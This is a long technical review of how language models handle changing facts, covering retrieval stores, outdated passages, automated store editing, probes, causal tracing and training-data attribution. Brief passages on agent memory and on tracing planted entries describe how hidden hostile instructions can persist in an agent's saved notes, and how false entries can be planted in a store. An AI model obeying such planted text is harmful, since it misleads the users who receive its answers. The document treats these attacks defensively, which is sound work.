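The answers clearly follow the index. But the copy trained on 2017 answers gave the outdated answer 10.2% of the time, compared with 3.5% for the other copy. Both used the same 2020 index, so the difference must come from training. A comparable model without retrieval, fine-tuned on the 2017 answers, got only 12.1% of the 2017 questions right, so the weights held little old knowledge that could override the new index, far less than current models hold.

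Both experiments also swapped one complete, consistent snapshot of Wikipedia for another, so the new index described each fact as it stood on a single date. *It's About Time* (2024) points out that replacing the whole collection isn't feasible when the data change often. An editor at the museum has to find the affected entries one at a time.

### One new director, five entries

Suppose that the museum's store has five entries that bear on who runs it.

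| Entry | Source and date | Text |
|---|---|---|
| A | Staff page, this March | "Reyes is the director of the Halden Museum." |
| B | Press release, two years old | "Lind, director of the Halden Museum, opened the new wing on Friday." |
| C | Loans page, undated | "Send loan requests to Lind, who signs every agreement." |
| D | City arts board, last year | "Members: Aas, Lind, Moe. One seat goes to the head of the Halden." |
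| E | Automatic summary, last year | "The museum's head, a former curator from Bergen, favours touring exhibitions." |

Only A and B name the director outright. The editor has already corrected A, and a search for "director" finds B. A search for "Lind" also finds C and D. Neither search finds E, which describes Lind without using the name or the word "director".

The entries need different treatment. B is a true report of what happened that Friday, so the editor should keep it and mark that Lind's term has ended. C needs a new name if Reyes now signs the agreements. D contains a fact that depends on the old one. If the seat belongs to the museum's head, Lind has probably lost it, but the city may not have appointed Reyes yet, so someone has to check. Correcting the older documents that E summarizes doesn't change E, so the editor has to regenerate or delete it.

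Other copies may exist outside the store. Some systems save answers to common questions, and a system with a saved answer to "Who runs the Halden?" would keep naming Lind without searching the store.

A retriever that answers questions well can be inadequate for maintaining the store, because answering the visitor's question takes one good entry, while repairing the store requires finding every affected entry. If a search with the text of the new staff page returns B and D but not C and E, its recall is one half, and two errors remain.

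### ERASE: editing old entries when a document arrives

In *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to automate this kind of repair. Their system, ERASE, stores short statements instead of passages. Each entry is a pair $(f,H)$, where $f$ is a fact and $H$ is its history, a list of dates on which the system marked the fact true or false. When a document $d$ arrives at time $\tau$, ERASE works through three steps.

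1. **Retrieve.** It finds the stored facts whose vectors have the highest dot products with the document's vector.
2. **Update.** A language model labels each retrieved fact. If the document supports the fact, ERASE adds (true, $\tau$) to its history. If the document has no bearing on it, nothing changes. If the document contradicts it, ERASE adds (false, $\tau$), and the model then tries to rewrite the fact as something true, using the document and the facts that survived. After news that Mary has lost her job at UPS, "Mary and Bob work at UPS" can become "Bob works at UPS".
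3. **Add.** The model extracts new facts from the document and stores them.

At answer time, the system retrieves facts in the usual way and puts their histories in the context with them.

Li and colleagues tested ERASE with two open models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 8B. On a stream of 1,149 news articles, it scored 13 points higher than ordinary retrieval with Mixtral and about 6 points higher with Llama. They also generated 100 long conversations between simulated people whose jobs, hobbies and relationships change. The speakers state every change in half of the conversations, but in the rest the system has to infer some of them, for example that a man who changes employer also changes colleagues. The table gives accuracy on facts that had changed at least twice. Its middle column shows results for a version that stores separate facts but never edits them.

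| Model and type of change | Ordinary retrieval | Separate facts, no editing | ERASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, stated | 50.9% | 52.7% | 57.9% |
| Llama, stated | 55.2% | 62.0% | 65.2% |
| Mixtral, inferred | 20.0% | 30.2% | 27.2% |
| Llama, inferred | 26.8% | 32.1% | 31.7% |

Editing helps with stated changes, though for Llama about two thirds of the improvement comes from splitting the text into facts. Editing adds nothing for inferred changes. It also lowers accuracy on facts that never changed. Mixtral got 82.0% of these right with ERASE and 86.0% with ordinary retrieval in the conversations with stated changes.

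Li and colleagues examined the failures on inferred changes and found that the search often missed facts that needed editing and that the models often failed to work out the consequences. Today's models would probably reason better. The search problem is harder to dismiss, because ERASE looks for facts that resemble the new document, and a fact can depend on the document without resembling it. An announcement that Reyes has succeeded Lind would probably retrieve entry B but might well miss the former curator from Bergen.

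Editing the store as new text arrives also takes computation. In the conversation test, ERASE used about 42,000 tokens to process each new stretch of conversation and 1,700 to answer each question. Putting the whole conversation in the context used 7,300 tokens per question, so ERASE used fewer tokens overall only after about eight questions per stretch. However, Mixtral answered 75.7% of questions about stated changes correctly with the whole conversation in the context, against 57.9% with ERASE, so putting all the relevant text in the context is the more accurate option when it fits.

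The model can also introduce mistakes when it edits, which may accumulate over many thousands of edits, and a false document can lead it to rewrite true entries. However, ERASE makes each edit as a separate operation that a person can review. In the version published the following year, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that adding ERASE to Self-RAG, a model trained to decide when to retrieve and to criticise its own output, also produced an 11% improvement. This suggests that cleaning the store and improving the reader are complementary.

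### Outdated passages beside current ones

Most operators add new documents and leave the old ones in place. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measures the harm this causes. It compares monthly copies of Wikipedia to generate 96,124 questions about facts that had changed, each with a current and an outdated answer. The experiments use 10,000 of these questions and test retrieval and answering separately.

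The search engine, which matched words and held both versions of each article, returned a current passage in the top five for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. Lowering the scores of older documents reduced the rate for outdated passages to 50%, but it also reduced the rate for current passages to 70%. The penalty also lowers the scores of many old pages that are still correct.

In the answering test, each model received four passages. In one condition, these were the current passage and three on similar subjects that didn't contain the answer. In the other, an outdated passage replaced one of those three.

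| Model | Right, no outdated passage | Right, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.7% | 80.8% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.4% | 68.5% | 5.2% | 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.2% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

In the remaining cases the model expressed uncertainty. Each prompt included the current date, the date each document was last changed, and an instruction to prioritize the newest information. The models still made three to five times as many errors when an outdated passage was present. Changing the order of the passages had opposite effects on different models. Llama 70B was right 88.0% of the time with the newest first, compared with 74.4% with the oldest first. Qwen did better with the oldest first, at 61.7% compared with 40.8%.

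Rerankers don't reliably remove outdated passages before they reach the model. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 rerankers on questions about current facts, each with one correct passage and 50 plausible but wrong ones. Among the wrong passages that a reranker placed above the correct one, between 84% and 98% were outdated, though this may partly reflect how many of the 50 were outdated to begin with. Adding a bonus for recent documents raised one ranking score on changing facts from 62 to 78, but lowered it on ordinary questions from 61 to 40. With a carefully chosen written instruction instead, the reranker scored 79 on changing facts and lost less than two points on ordinary questions.

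### Recording when a fact stopped being true

The date on the museum's two-year-old press release doesn't show whether Lind is still director, because many two-year-old facts are still true. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested models on documents that were outdated rather than just old, using official guidance that had later changed. The study collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform rules, and counted a failure only when a model answered correctly without any document and then wrongly after receiving the outdated one. With no instruction to trust the document, a Llama model failed in 30% of cases and a Qwen model in 37%. An explicit instruction to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. In a further test, GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, answered 83 medical questions correctly but got 74 of them wrong when given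 a single outdated document. Unlike Ouyang and colleagues, Ahmed and colleagues gave the models no current document to compare with the old one.

For 50 of the reversals, the old document stayed the same and only the date on which the question was supposedly asked changed. The document still applied at the earlier date but not at the later one. Giving the models the dates alone made little difference to their answers. When a sentence or small table also gave the date the guidance stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. The largest Llama model switched in 47 with the sentence and in all 50 with the table. These were multiple-choice questions with the end date spelled out, so ordinary use will be less clear-cut. Still, the result supports adding "Lind held the post until March" to entry B, which takes little work.

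Yadav describes a way to supply that end date automatically for simple facts. The system breaks each new statement into a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Halden Museum, director, Reyes). If the store has an active entry with the same subject and relation but a different object, the system fills in the old entry's end date, links it to its replacement and stops retrieving it. It keeps the old entry so that an auditor can still see what the store held last year. On four small tests of changing software facts, this method was 95% to 100% accurate, compared with 20% to 47% for ordinary retrieval.

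That margin exaggerates the benefit. The tests used templates with 20 to 30 cases each, and the texts deliberately had no dates or other signs of which version was newer, so ordinary retrieval could only guess or decline to answer. The rule also works only on sentences that can be broken cleanly into parts. It would retire a plain statement that Lind is the director, and perhaps entry B, but C, D and E would stay active because they don't state who the director is.

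Ahmed and colleagues tested a reranker that favoured recent documents. It cut these failures by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It helped little when dates were missing, and could rank the outdated document first when they were wrong.

### Stores that an agent writes for itself

Many AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over several steps, save notes for later sessions. The store then contains text that the model wrote, and the model can later retrieve its own mistakes as evidence. Suppose the museum's assistant retrieves entry B one morning, answers "Lind", and ends the session by saving the note "Confirmed that Lind is the director." The next day, a search returns both B and the note. The note only repeats B's outdated claim, but the two look like separate sources that agree. If the editor now deletes B, the note stays in the store.

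In their paper on agents' notes, Xu and colleagues warn that if an agent saves material automatically, hostile instructions hidden in one web page can carry over into every later session. An operator can reduce this risk by requiring a check before anything is saved, so that untrusted text can't enter the store directly.

The museum's operator could find the copied error if the note named the agent as its author and recorded the session, the model version and the entries in the agent's context at the time. An operator who withdrew B could then find everything derived from it, and a reranker or reader could avoid counting B and the note as independent sources.

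These links tend to break when an agent merges entries in its memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, observes that each chunk in a store nominally has a source, but that systems drop the sources when they merge chunks. If the assistant merges ten notes into a paragraph about the museum, the paragraph should list all ten notes and the documents behind them. Merging can also lose facts. An early version of Yadav's system merged similar entries and had 62% accuracy on questions about a software project, compared with 86% for ordinary retrieval, which kept every entry.

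### Tracing planted entries

Anyone who can add text to a store can plant a false entry. To work, the entry has to match a question well enough for the retriever to select it, and it has to support the wrong answer plausibly. The experiments with outdated documents suggest that models will often give the false answer, since those documents were also wrong by the time the question was asked.

An investigation starts from a wrong answer $y$ to a question $x$ and uses the log to rebuild the set of entries $Z$ that the model received. The investigator then removes one entry $z$ at a time, runs the model again and measures the change:

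$$\Delta_z=p(y\mid x,Z)-p(y\mid x,Z\setminus\{z\})$$

A large positive value means the wrong answer depended on $z$. Investigators who can't see the model's probabilities can estimate them from repeated runs. The method can fail when two planted entries make the same false claim, because removing either one leaves the other in place and both values come out near zero. Testing every combination of 20 entries would take over a million runs, so it is more practical to supply each entry alone, or to remove all entries that share an author or upload date at once.

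Once the investigator has found a responsible entry, they can use its record to identify the account that added it and find anything else from that account. They can follow links between entries to find the notes and summaries that drew on it. They can also search the logs for every answer whose context included the entry, which gives them a list of people who may have received false information and a set of questions to run again after the entries are removed.

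## Finding out which facts the weights hold

The weights have no entries to search and no log to read, so an auditor has to start with closed-book tests. Switching off retrieval isn't always enough, because other text in the context can also supply the answer. If the museum assistant's standing instructions include "Our director is Reyes", the answer "Reyes" doesn't show whether the weights hold that fact.

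A single answer is weak evidence, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. If the weights give Lind a probability of 0.5 and Reyes 0.3, eight runs will usually produce both names. The auditor asks many times and records how often each answer appears. The auditor then rewords the question ("Who runs the Halden?") and reverses it ("Which museum does Lind direct?") to test whether the result depends on how the question is asked.

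### Stored but not recalled

A wrong answer doesn't show that the fact is missing from the weights. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate missing facts from facts that a model holds but fails to produce. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models, sampling eight answers to each question. A question's grade is the share of right answers among those that a grading model could mark as right or wrong:

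$$g(q)=\frac{c_q}{c_q+i_q}$$

One study tested whether a model holds a fact at all by giving it the original Wikipedia text, cut off just before the answer, and having it either continue the sentence or answer a question about it. The model counted as "encoding" the fact if it scored above 0.5 on either task. To count as "knowing" the fact, it had to score above 0.5 on each of four ordinary questions, two direct and two reversed, without the Wikipedia text.

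The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without step-by-step reasoning. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two easier tests, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four questions. The surrounding text might also let a model work out an answer it doesn't remember, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts.

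Reversed questions caused many of the recall failures. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it encoded when the question was direct and 74% when it was reversed. With multiple-choice answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could often recognise an answer they couldn't produce. Rewording the questions made no significant difference in 104 statistical tests, but these compared whole sets of scores, so recall of an individual fact may still depend on the wording.

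The museum's auditor can also test a model with cut-off text. Given an old press release that ends at "The new wing was opened on Friday by the museum's director," the model may supply "Lind" even if it answers "I don't know" when asked directly who the director is. The published figures may not apply to questions about a museum's director, because Calderon and colleagues chose only facts that don't change over time.

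### How often the training text states a fact

Two studies from 2023 showed that models are worse at rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, and found that accuracy rose with the count. Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy also rose with the popularity of the people and things in the question. Popularity is easier to measure, but it only approximates what a model saw in training.

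In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) avoided the stand-in by using nanochat, a family of small models trained on a public collection of 97 million web documents. For each question in two standard sets, they searched the collection for documents containing the answer, then used another model to discard chance matches. They found supporting documents for 66.2% of the questions in Natural Questions and 70.9% of those in SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The table shows how often the answers from one 1.9-billion-parameter nanochat model exactly matched the correct ones.

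| Condition | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| No supporting document found, closed-book | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Supporting document found, closed-book | 19.6% | 11.4% |
| Supporting document found and supplied | 46.8% | 46.5% |

The model almost never answered correctly when the search had found no support in its training text. When the search did find support, the model still missed four in five of the Natural Questions. In the larger nanochat models, accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in more than 50 documents as for those found in one to five. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, got about 1% or less right and showed no such increase with frequency. Supplying a passage from the training text weakened the effect of frequency but didn't remove it.

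Facts that appear often may also be easier in other ways, and the researchers didn't vary the frequency themselves. They also examined only 100 documents per question, so the counts can't distinguish a common fact from a very common one. Still, because they knew the training text, they could rule out that the answer was missing from it, which an auditor of a commercial model usually can't do.

In much larger models, rarity seems to affect recall more than storage. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 63.3% of those from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed. In Gemma 3, a family of smaller open models, encoding failures fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, but recall failures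 became more common as the models stored more. When a model fails a closed-book question about an obscure museum, the failure is therefore weaker evidence that its weights lack the fact if the model is large than if it is small.

### Bringing a stored fact out

Letting a model reason before it answers can recover some facts that it encodes but doesn't recall directly. In models designed to reason, this recovered 40% to 65% of such facts, compared with at most 20% of the facts they didn't encode. The questions needed no chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model reach an answer it already stores.

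*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) also found that reasoning let models recall facts they otherwise couldn't reach, but when a model invented facts while reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be false. Models also don't reason in the most useful way by default. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that explicitly telling them to think step by step improved recall. An auditor should test with reasoning off, with reasoning on, and with that instruction added.

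Further training can have a similar effect, even if it never mentions the fact. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, tested this on two open Qwen3 models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to each question and training makes the better ones more likely. The researchers trained on facts that the model got wrong and whose subject and answer never appeared together in a large sample of web text. They then tested facts whose subject and answer often appeared together but which the model had also got wrong, in three separate runs. The two sets covered different kinds of relation, so the training couldn't supply the test answers.

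Accuracy on the test facts rose from 0% to 10.1% for the smaller model and to 7.05% for the larger. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same training facts reached only 0.96% and 0.64%, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the gain came from generating new answers as the model changed. The smaller model reached 2.4% when trained on a fixed set of its own correct answers, and 9.6% when that set was refreshed throughout training.

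The model still couldn't recall about nine in ten of the test facts, and two names appearing together in the training text doesn't prove that the text stated the fact. Even so, if an attempt to remove a fact stops "Lind" from appearing in closed-book tests, later training on unrelated questions might bring it back, so the auditor should repeat the tests after every round of training.

### Reading answers from the activations

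All the tests so far depend on what the model writes. An engineer with access to the model can also examine its activations, the numbers that it computes at each layer while processing a text. A linear probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. It multiplies each by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, for example the probability that an answer is right:

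$$S(q,a)=\sigma\left(w^\top h(q,a)+b\right)$$

Here $h(q,a)$ is the vector of activations for question $q$ with answer $a$, $w$ and $b$ are the parameters the probe learns, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used such a probe to look for facts that a model holds but doesn't express. They measured knowledge by ranking. For each question, they paired every right answer with every wrong one and calculated the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher:

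$$K=\frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

They could then apply the same measure to the probe's scores and to scores from the model's output, such as the probability that it writes a given answer.

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus from Volvo Buses that shares its name with a BMW engine. The researchers scored two right answers and four wrong ones, which gave eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. Ranked by these probabilities, the right answer came first in three of the eight pairs. When the researchers asked the model whether each answer was true and ranked the answers by the probability of "True", the right answer came first in five. With the probe, it came first in all eight.

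Across about 1,700 questions and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's ranking score was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best score from the output. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 and 14% for Llama 3. On 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked a right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts. So even 1,000 closed-book samples can miss a fact that the weights hold.

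A probe could in principle learn the answers from its own training instead of finding them in the model. The researchers guarded against this by testing it on questions it wasn't trained on. They also ranked many candidate answers to the same question, since a probe that detected only the model's uncertainty would struggle to pick the right one. But they used only one wording of each question, and a single mislabelled candidate can change whether a ranking counts as perfect.

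A successful probe shows that information can be decoded from the model's activations, but not that the model uses it when writing an answer. In the Volvo case, whatever the probe detected had too little influence on the output to stop the model from favouring BMW.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

To find out what the model uses, researchers need some idea of how it might look up a fact. Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running vector for each position.

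In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that the feed-forward part works like a key-value memory. It contains two large matrices of weights. The rows of the first act as keys $k_j$, and the columns of the second act as values $v_j$. Leaving out some scaling, the output for an incoming vector $x$ is

$$m(x)=\sum_j \phi(k_j^\top x)\,v_j$$

where $\phi$ is a simple function that suppresses weak matches. If $x$ matches a key, the layer adds more of the corresponding value to the running vector. When the model has processed the words "Halden Museum", matching keys might add values that later raise the probability of "Lind".

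The calculation resembles a search of the retrieval store, which also compares vectors by dot product, but these keys and values have no text, date or source attached. A single key-value pair also doesn't necessarily correspond to a single fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treat the whole second matrix as the memory, with facts spread across its numbers.

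### Causal tracing in three runs

Activation patching tests whether a particular activation affects a model's answer by copying it from one run into another and checking whether the output changes. Meng and colleagues used a version called causal tracing to look for where a model recalls a fact. Causal tracing takes three runs, shown here with their prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

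1. **Clean run.** The model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher saves every activation and the probability of "Seattle".
2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model loses much of the information about the subject. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. **Restored run.** The researcher repeats the corrupted run but replaces one activation, at a chosen word and layer, with the saved one from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

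If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored activation carried information that helps produce the answer. Repeating the third run for every word and layer gives a map of where such information lies. Because the noise harms some facts more than others, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, divide the recovery by the original loss:

$$\text{score}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

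A score of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. In their example about the Space Needle, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. If a restored activation raised it to 0.46, the score would be about 0.5. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same score, written as a percentage, for models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

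Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. The researchers concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers carries the result to where the model produces the answer.

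In a further test, they restored early activations but kept the feed-forward outputs at that token in their corrupted state. The early activations then lost their effect, which supports the idea that the feed-forward parts recall the fact. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) later repeated the tracing and found the overall pattern less stable than first reported. Many individual facts did not show the separation between middle and late layers.

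A high score shows that an activation is causally involved, which is a stronger finding than a successful probe provides. But the restored run starts from a damaged prompt, and the model may reach the same answer in other ways when the prompt is intact. To show that a component matters in ordinary operation, a researcher has to switch it off or alter it while the model processes a normal prompt, and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the component may still have contributed to it in the normal run, because other parts of the model may have compensated for the change.

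### Where tracing points and where edits work

Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to decide where to change a fact. Their method, ROME, makes a small change to one feed-forward matrix in a middle layer. It worked well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found the right place.

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work best at the layers with the highest tracing scores. Hase and colleagues tested this by tracing 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and using ROME to replace each fact at several layers. The correlation between tracing score and editing success was slightly negative at layer 6, ROME's usual target, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing score raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts also appeared to lie outside the layers that the editing methods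 normally change.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing scores to explain. This is a reason for caution, but Hase and colleagues report the same result with other editing methods, models, datasets and measures of success. They also designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible. In this task, the edit had to restore the true answer despite noise in the subject. Tracing scores did predict success there, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

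Tracing may still find where the model recalls a fact, despite this result. Each layer adds to the same running vector, so an edit in one layer can override a fact that the model recalls in another. Meng and colleagues had suggested that any middle layer could store a given fact equally well. Finding where the model recalls Lind therefore doesn't establish where to put Reyes. A successful edit also doesn't prove that the old fact was stored at that spot, or that it is gone.

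In 2026, Calderon and colleagues, who cite this study among others, still considered it uncertain whether internal methods in general can reliably establish that a model holds a fact. This is one reason they rely on behavioural tests, which also work on models whose weights are private.

### Two answers in the same weights

The weights can also hold both the old fact and the new one. Years of news stories name Lind as the museum's director, and a story from just before the end of training might name Reyes. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied such contradictions in four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They wrote short biographies of 2,000 invented people. For half of them, they wrote a second biography that differed in one fact, such as the university the person attended. They trained one copy of each model on all the biographies and another on a version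 without the contradictions.

The researchers used the logit lens, which converts the running vector at each layer into next-word probabilities, to follow the prediction through the layers. In GPT-2 XL, both copies' predictions became steadily more certain until about layer 40 of 48. After that, predictions from the copy without contradictions continued to become more certain, while those from the other copy became less certain as a rival answer gained probability. The other three models showed the same pattern in their final layers.

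The researchers then tried to switch the conflicted model from one answer to the other. Attention in each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and the researchers identified the heads that contributed most to each answer. Switching off the heads behind the current answer produced the other one in 43% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. Because the prompt was undamaged, this is evidence that the model uses these heads in ordinary operation. Amplifying the heads behind the other answer worked in 84% to 99% of cases.

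These interventions were less reliable on real facts. When the researchers trained the models on texts about real subjects, some with a false version of a fact added, amplifying heads produced the other answer in only 48% to 78% of cases. The same heads often supported both answers, perhaps because the models had already been trained on many other texts containing the real names. Even in this test, the researchers added the contradictions in a late round of training, so contradictions that a model learns during its original training may behave differently.

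Pham and colleagues also looked for a shared set of attention heads that settles contradictions in general, and found little sign of one. Heads that contributed in at least half of the invented cases switched the answer about half the time at best, and much less often for real facts. They suggest that separate parts of the network retrieve each version, and that the prompt determines which is stronger. But their experiments changed only attention, so they don't show what the feed-forward layers contribute. The search for shared heads was also fairly coarse.

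If that account is right, a model that answers "Reyes" to a plain question may still produce "Lind" when the prompt resembles the old news stories. The museum's auditor should therefore ask who holds the post now, using prompts that imitate texts from before and after the change, and check the answers for both names.

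## Tracing a remembered fact to its training documents

Suppose the museum's model still names Lind as director in closed-book tests. The auditor may then ask where the model learned this, perhaps to fix the source before the next round of training. The question can mean three things: which documents state that Lind is the director, which documents raised the model's probability of answering "Lind", or which documents contain the wording that the answer repeats. One old press release could fit all three descriptions, but the documents often differ. For example, pages about other people called Lind could make the name more likely without mentioning the museum.

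Training-data attribution means estimating which training documents caused or shaped an output. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) calls this contributive attribution and distinguishes it from corroborative attribution, which looks for sources that support the output. An auditor needs corroborative attribution to find evidence that Lind was director, and contributive attribution to find out what to remove from the training set.

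### Searching for statements of the fact

The easiest way to find documents that state a fact is to search the training text with BM25, a word-matching rule. The auditor enters the question and the answer together. BM25 gives rare words such as "Halden" more weight than common ones such as "director".

BM25 doesn't use the model, so it returns the same list whether the model answers "Lind" or "Reyes". Only some of the documents it returns could have taught the fact. *FASTTRACK* (2024) describes a search for the claim that a company's network reached more than 100 million visitors a month. The first result supported the claim, the second contradicted it and the third was unrelated. BM25 also found far fewer of the right documents when the researchers paraphrased their queries. An auditor should therefore search with several wordings and check whether each result supports the fact.

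### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more during training. For a document $d$ and a question with its answer $q$, the score is

$$I(d,q)=\nabla_\theta L(q)^\top\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(d)$$

$L(q)$ is the loss on the answer, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it, so a lower loss means a more likely answer. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L(q)$ has one number for each model weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. $\nabla_\theta L(d)$ is the gradient of the loss on the document's text. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the weight changes that help the model predict the press release also make "Lind" a more likely answer.

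$H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights change. In directions where the loss curves sharply, one document can't move the weights far, because that would greatly increase the loss on the rest of the training data. Multiplying by the inverse, $H^{-1}$, reduces how much those directions contribute to the score.

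Take an invented model with two weights. The question has the gradient $(2,1)$, document A has $(1,3)$ and document B has $(2,0)$. Without the Hessian, A scores $2\times1+1\times3=5$ and B scores 4. If the training loss curves ten times as sharply for the second weight as for the first, then $H^{-1}$ divides the second term by 10. A's score falls to 2.3 while B's stays at 4, so B is now the more influential document. (A high score means that more weight on the document would make the answer more likely. A negative score means less likely.)

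For a model with 8 billion weights, the full Hessian would have about 64 billion billion entries, so practical methods approximate it or leave it out. TracIn leaves it out and adds up the products of the two gradients at several saved points in training. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates the curvature within it. Other methods shrink the gradients by random projection, which replaces billions of numbers with thousands while roughly preserving the products between gradients. Many methods also scale every gradient to the same length, because otherwise a few unusual documents with huge gradients can rank highest for every question.

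*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first work to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million parameters. It analysed models before the fine-tuning that turns them into assistants, so its scores concern how a model first became able to produce a response, not why the finished assistant produces that response rather than another. The influential documents also changed considerably with model size, so an auditor can't assume that a small model's results apply to a large one.

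### Matching the exact words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds training text repeated in a model's output. It works with OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish all their training data. The largest model's training data came to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace runs in four steps after the model has finished a response.

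1. It finds the longest stretches of the response that appear word for word in the training data. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, judged by how rare their words are, at a rate of about one for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. It fetches up to ten documents containing each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and uses BM25 to rank the documents by relevance to the whole conversation.

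The search is fast because the system has built an index of every position in the training data, sorted by the text that starts there, so it can find a phrase much as a person finds a word in a dictionary. On 98 conversations, with responses averaging 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds per response.

If the museum's model writes "Lind is the director of the Halden Museum", OLMoTrace may find those words in an old press release or in an article that reads "It is no longer true that Lind is the director of the Halden Museum". Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the output or as evidence for it.

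Exact matching also misses documents that state the fact in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows a similar problem in program code, where each renamed variable interrupts the match. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. Above 15 tokens, the tool broke the code into short fragments shared by many documents, and the true source no longer ranked first.

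### Early tests of fact tracing

In 2022 no one had measured how well attribution methods trace facts, partly because no one knew which documents had taught a model which facts. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) created cases where they could be fairly confident of the sources. They fine-tuned a small model, mT5, on sentences from Wikipedia and selected facts that it got wrong before this training and right afterwards. They treated the sentences stating each fact as its true sources and tested whether each method could pick them out from a few hundred others.

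Each method's score is its mean reciprocal rank. For each question, a method gets 1 if its highest-ranked true source comes first, one half if that source comes second, one third if third, and so on, and its score is the average over all questions. BM25 scored 0.78. The best attribution method, which combined gradients with a comparison of the model's internal vectors, scored 0.68.

One likely reason is saturation. mT5 had already trained on Wikipedia, so it may have been close to the right answer before fine-tuning. Facts that a model already predicts well produce small gradients, which leave influence methods little to measure. The test sentences also shared many words with their sources, which helps BM25.

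Akyürek and colleagues removed both factors in a second test, which used invented facts about numbered entities. Each entity had four names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". TracIn now scored a perfect 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88. Among the first ten results, 99.5% of TracIn's were true sources, compared with 52% of BM25's.

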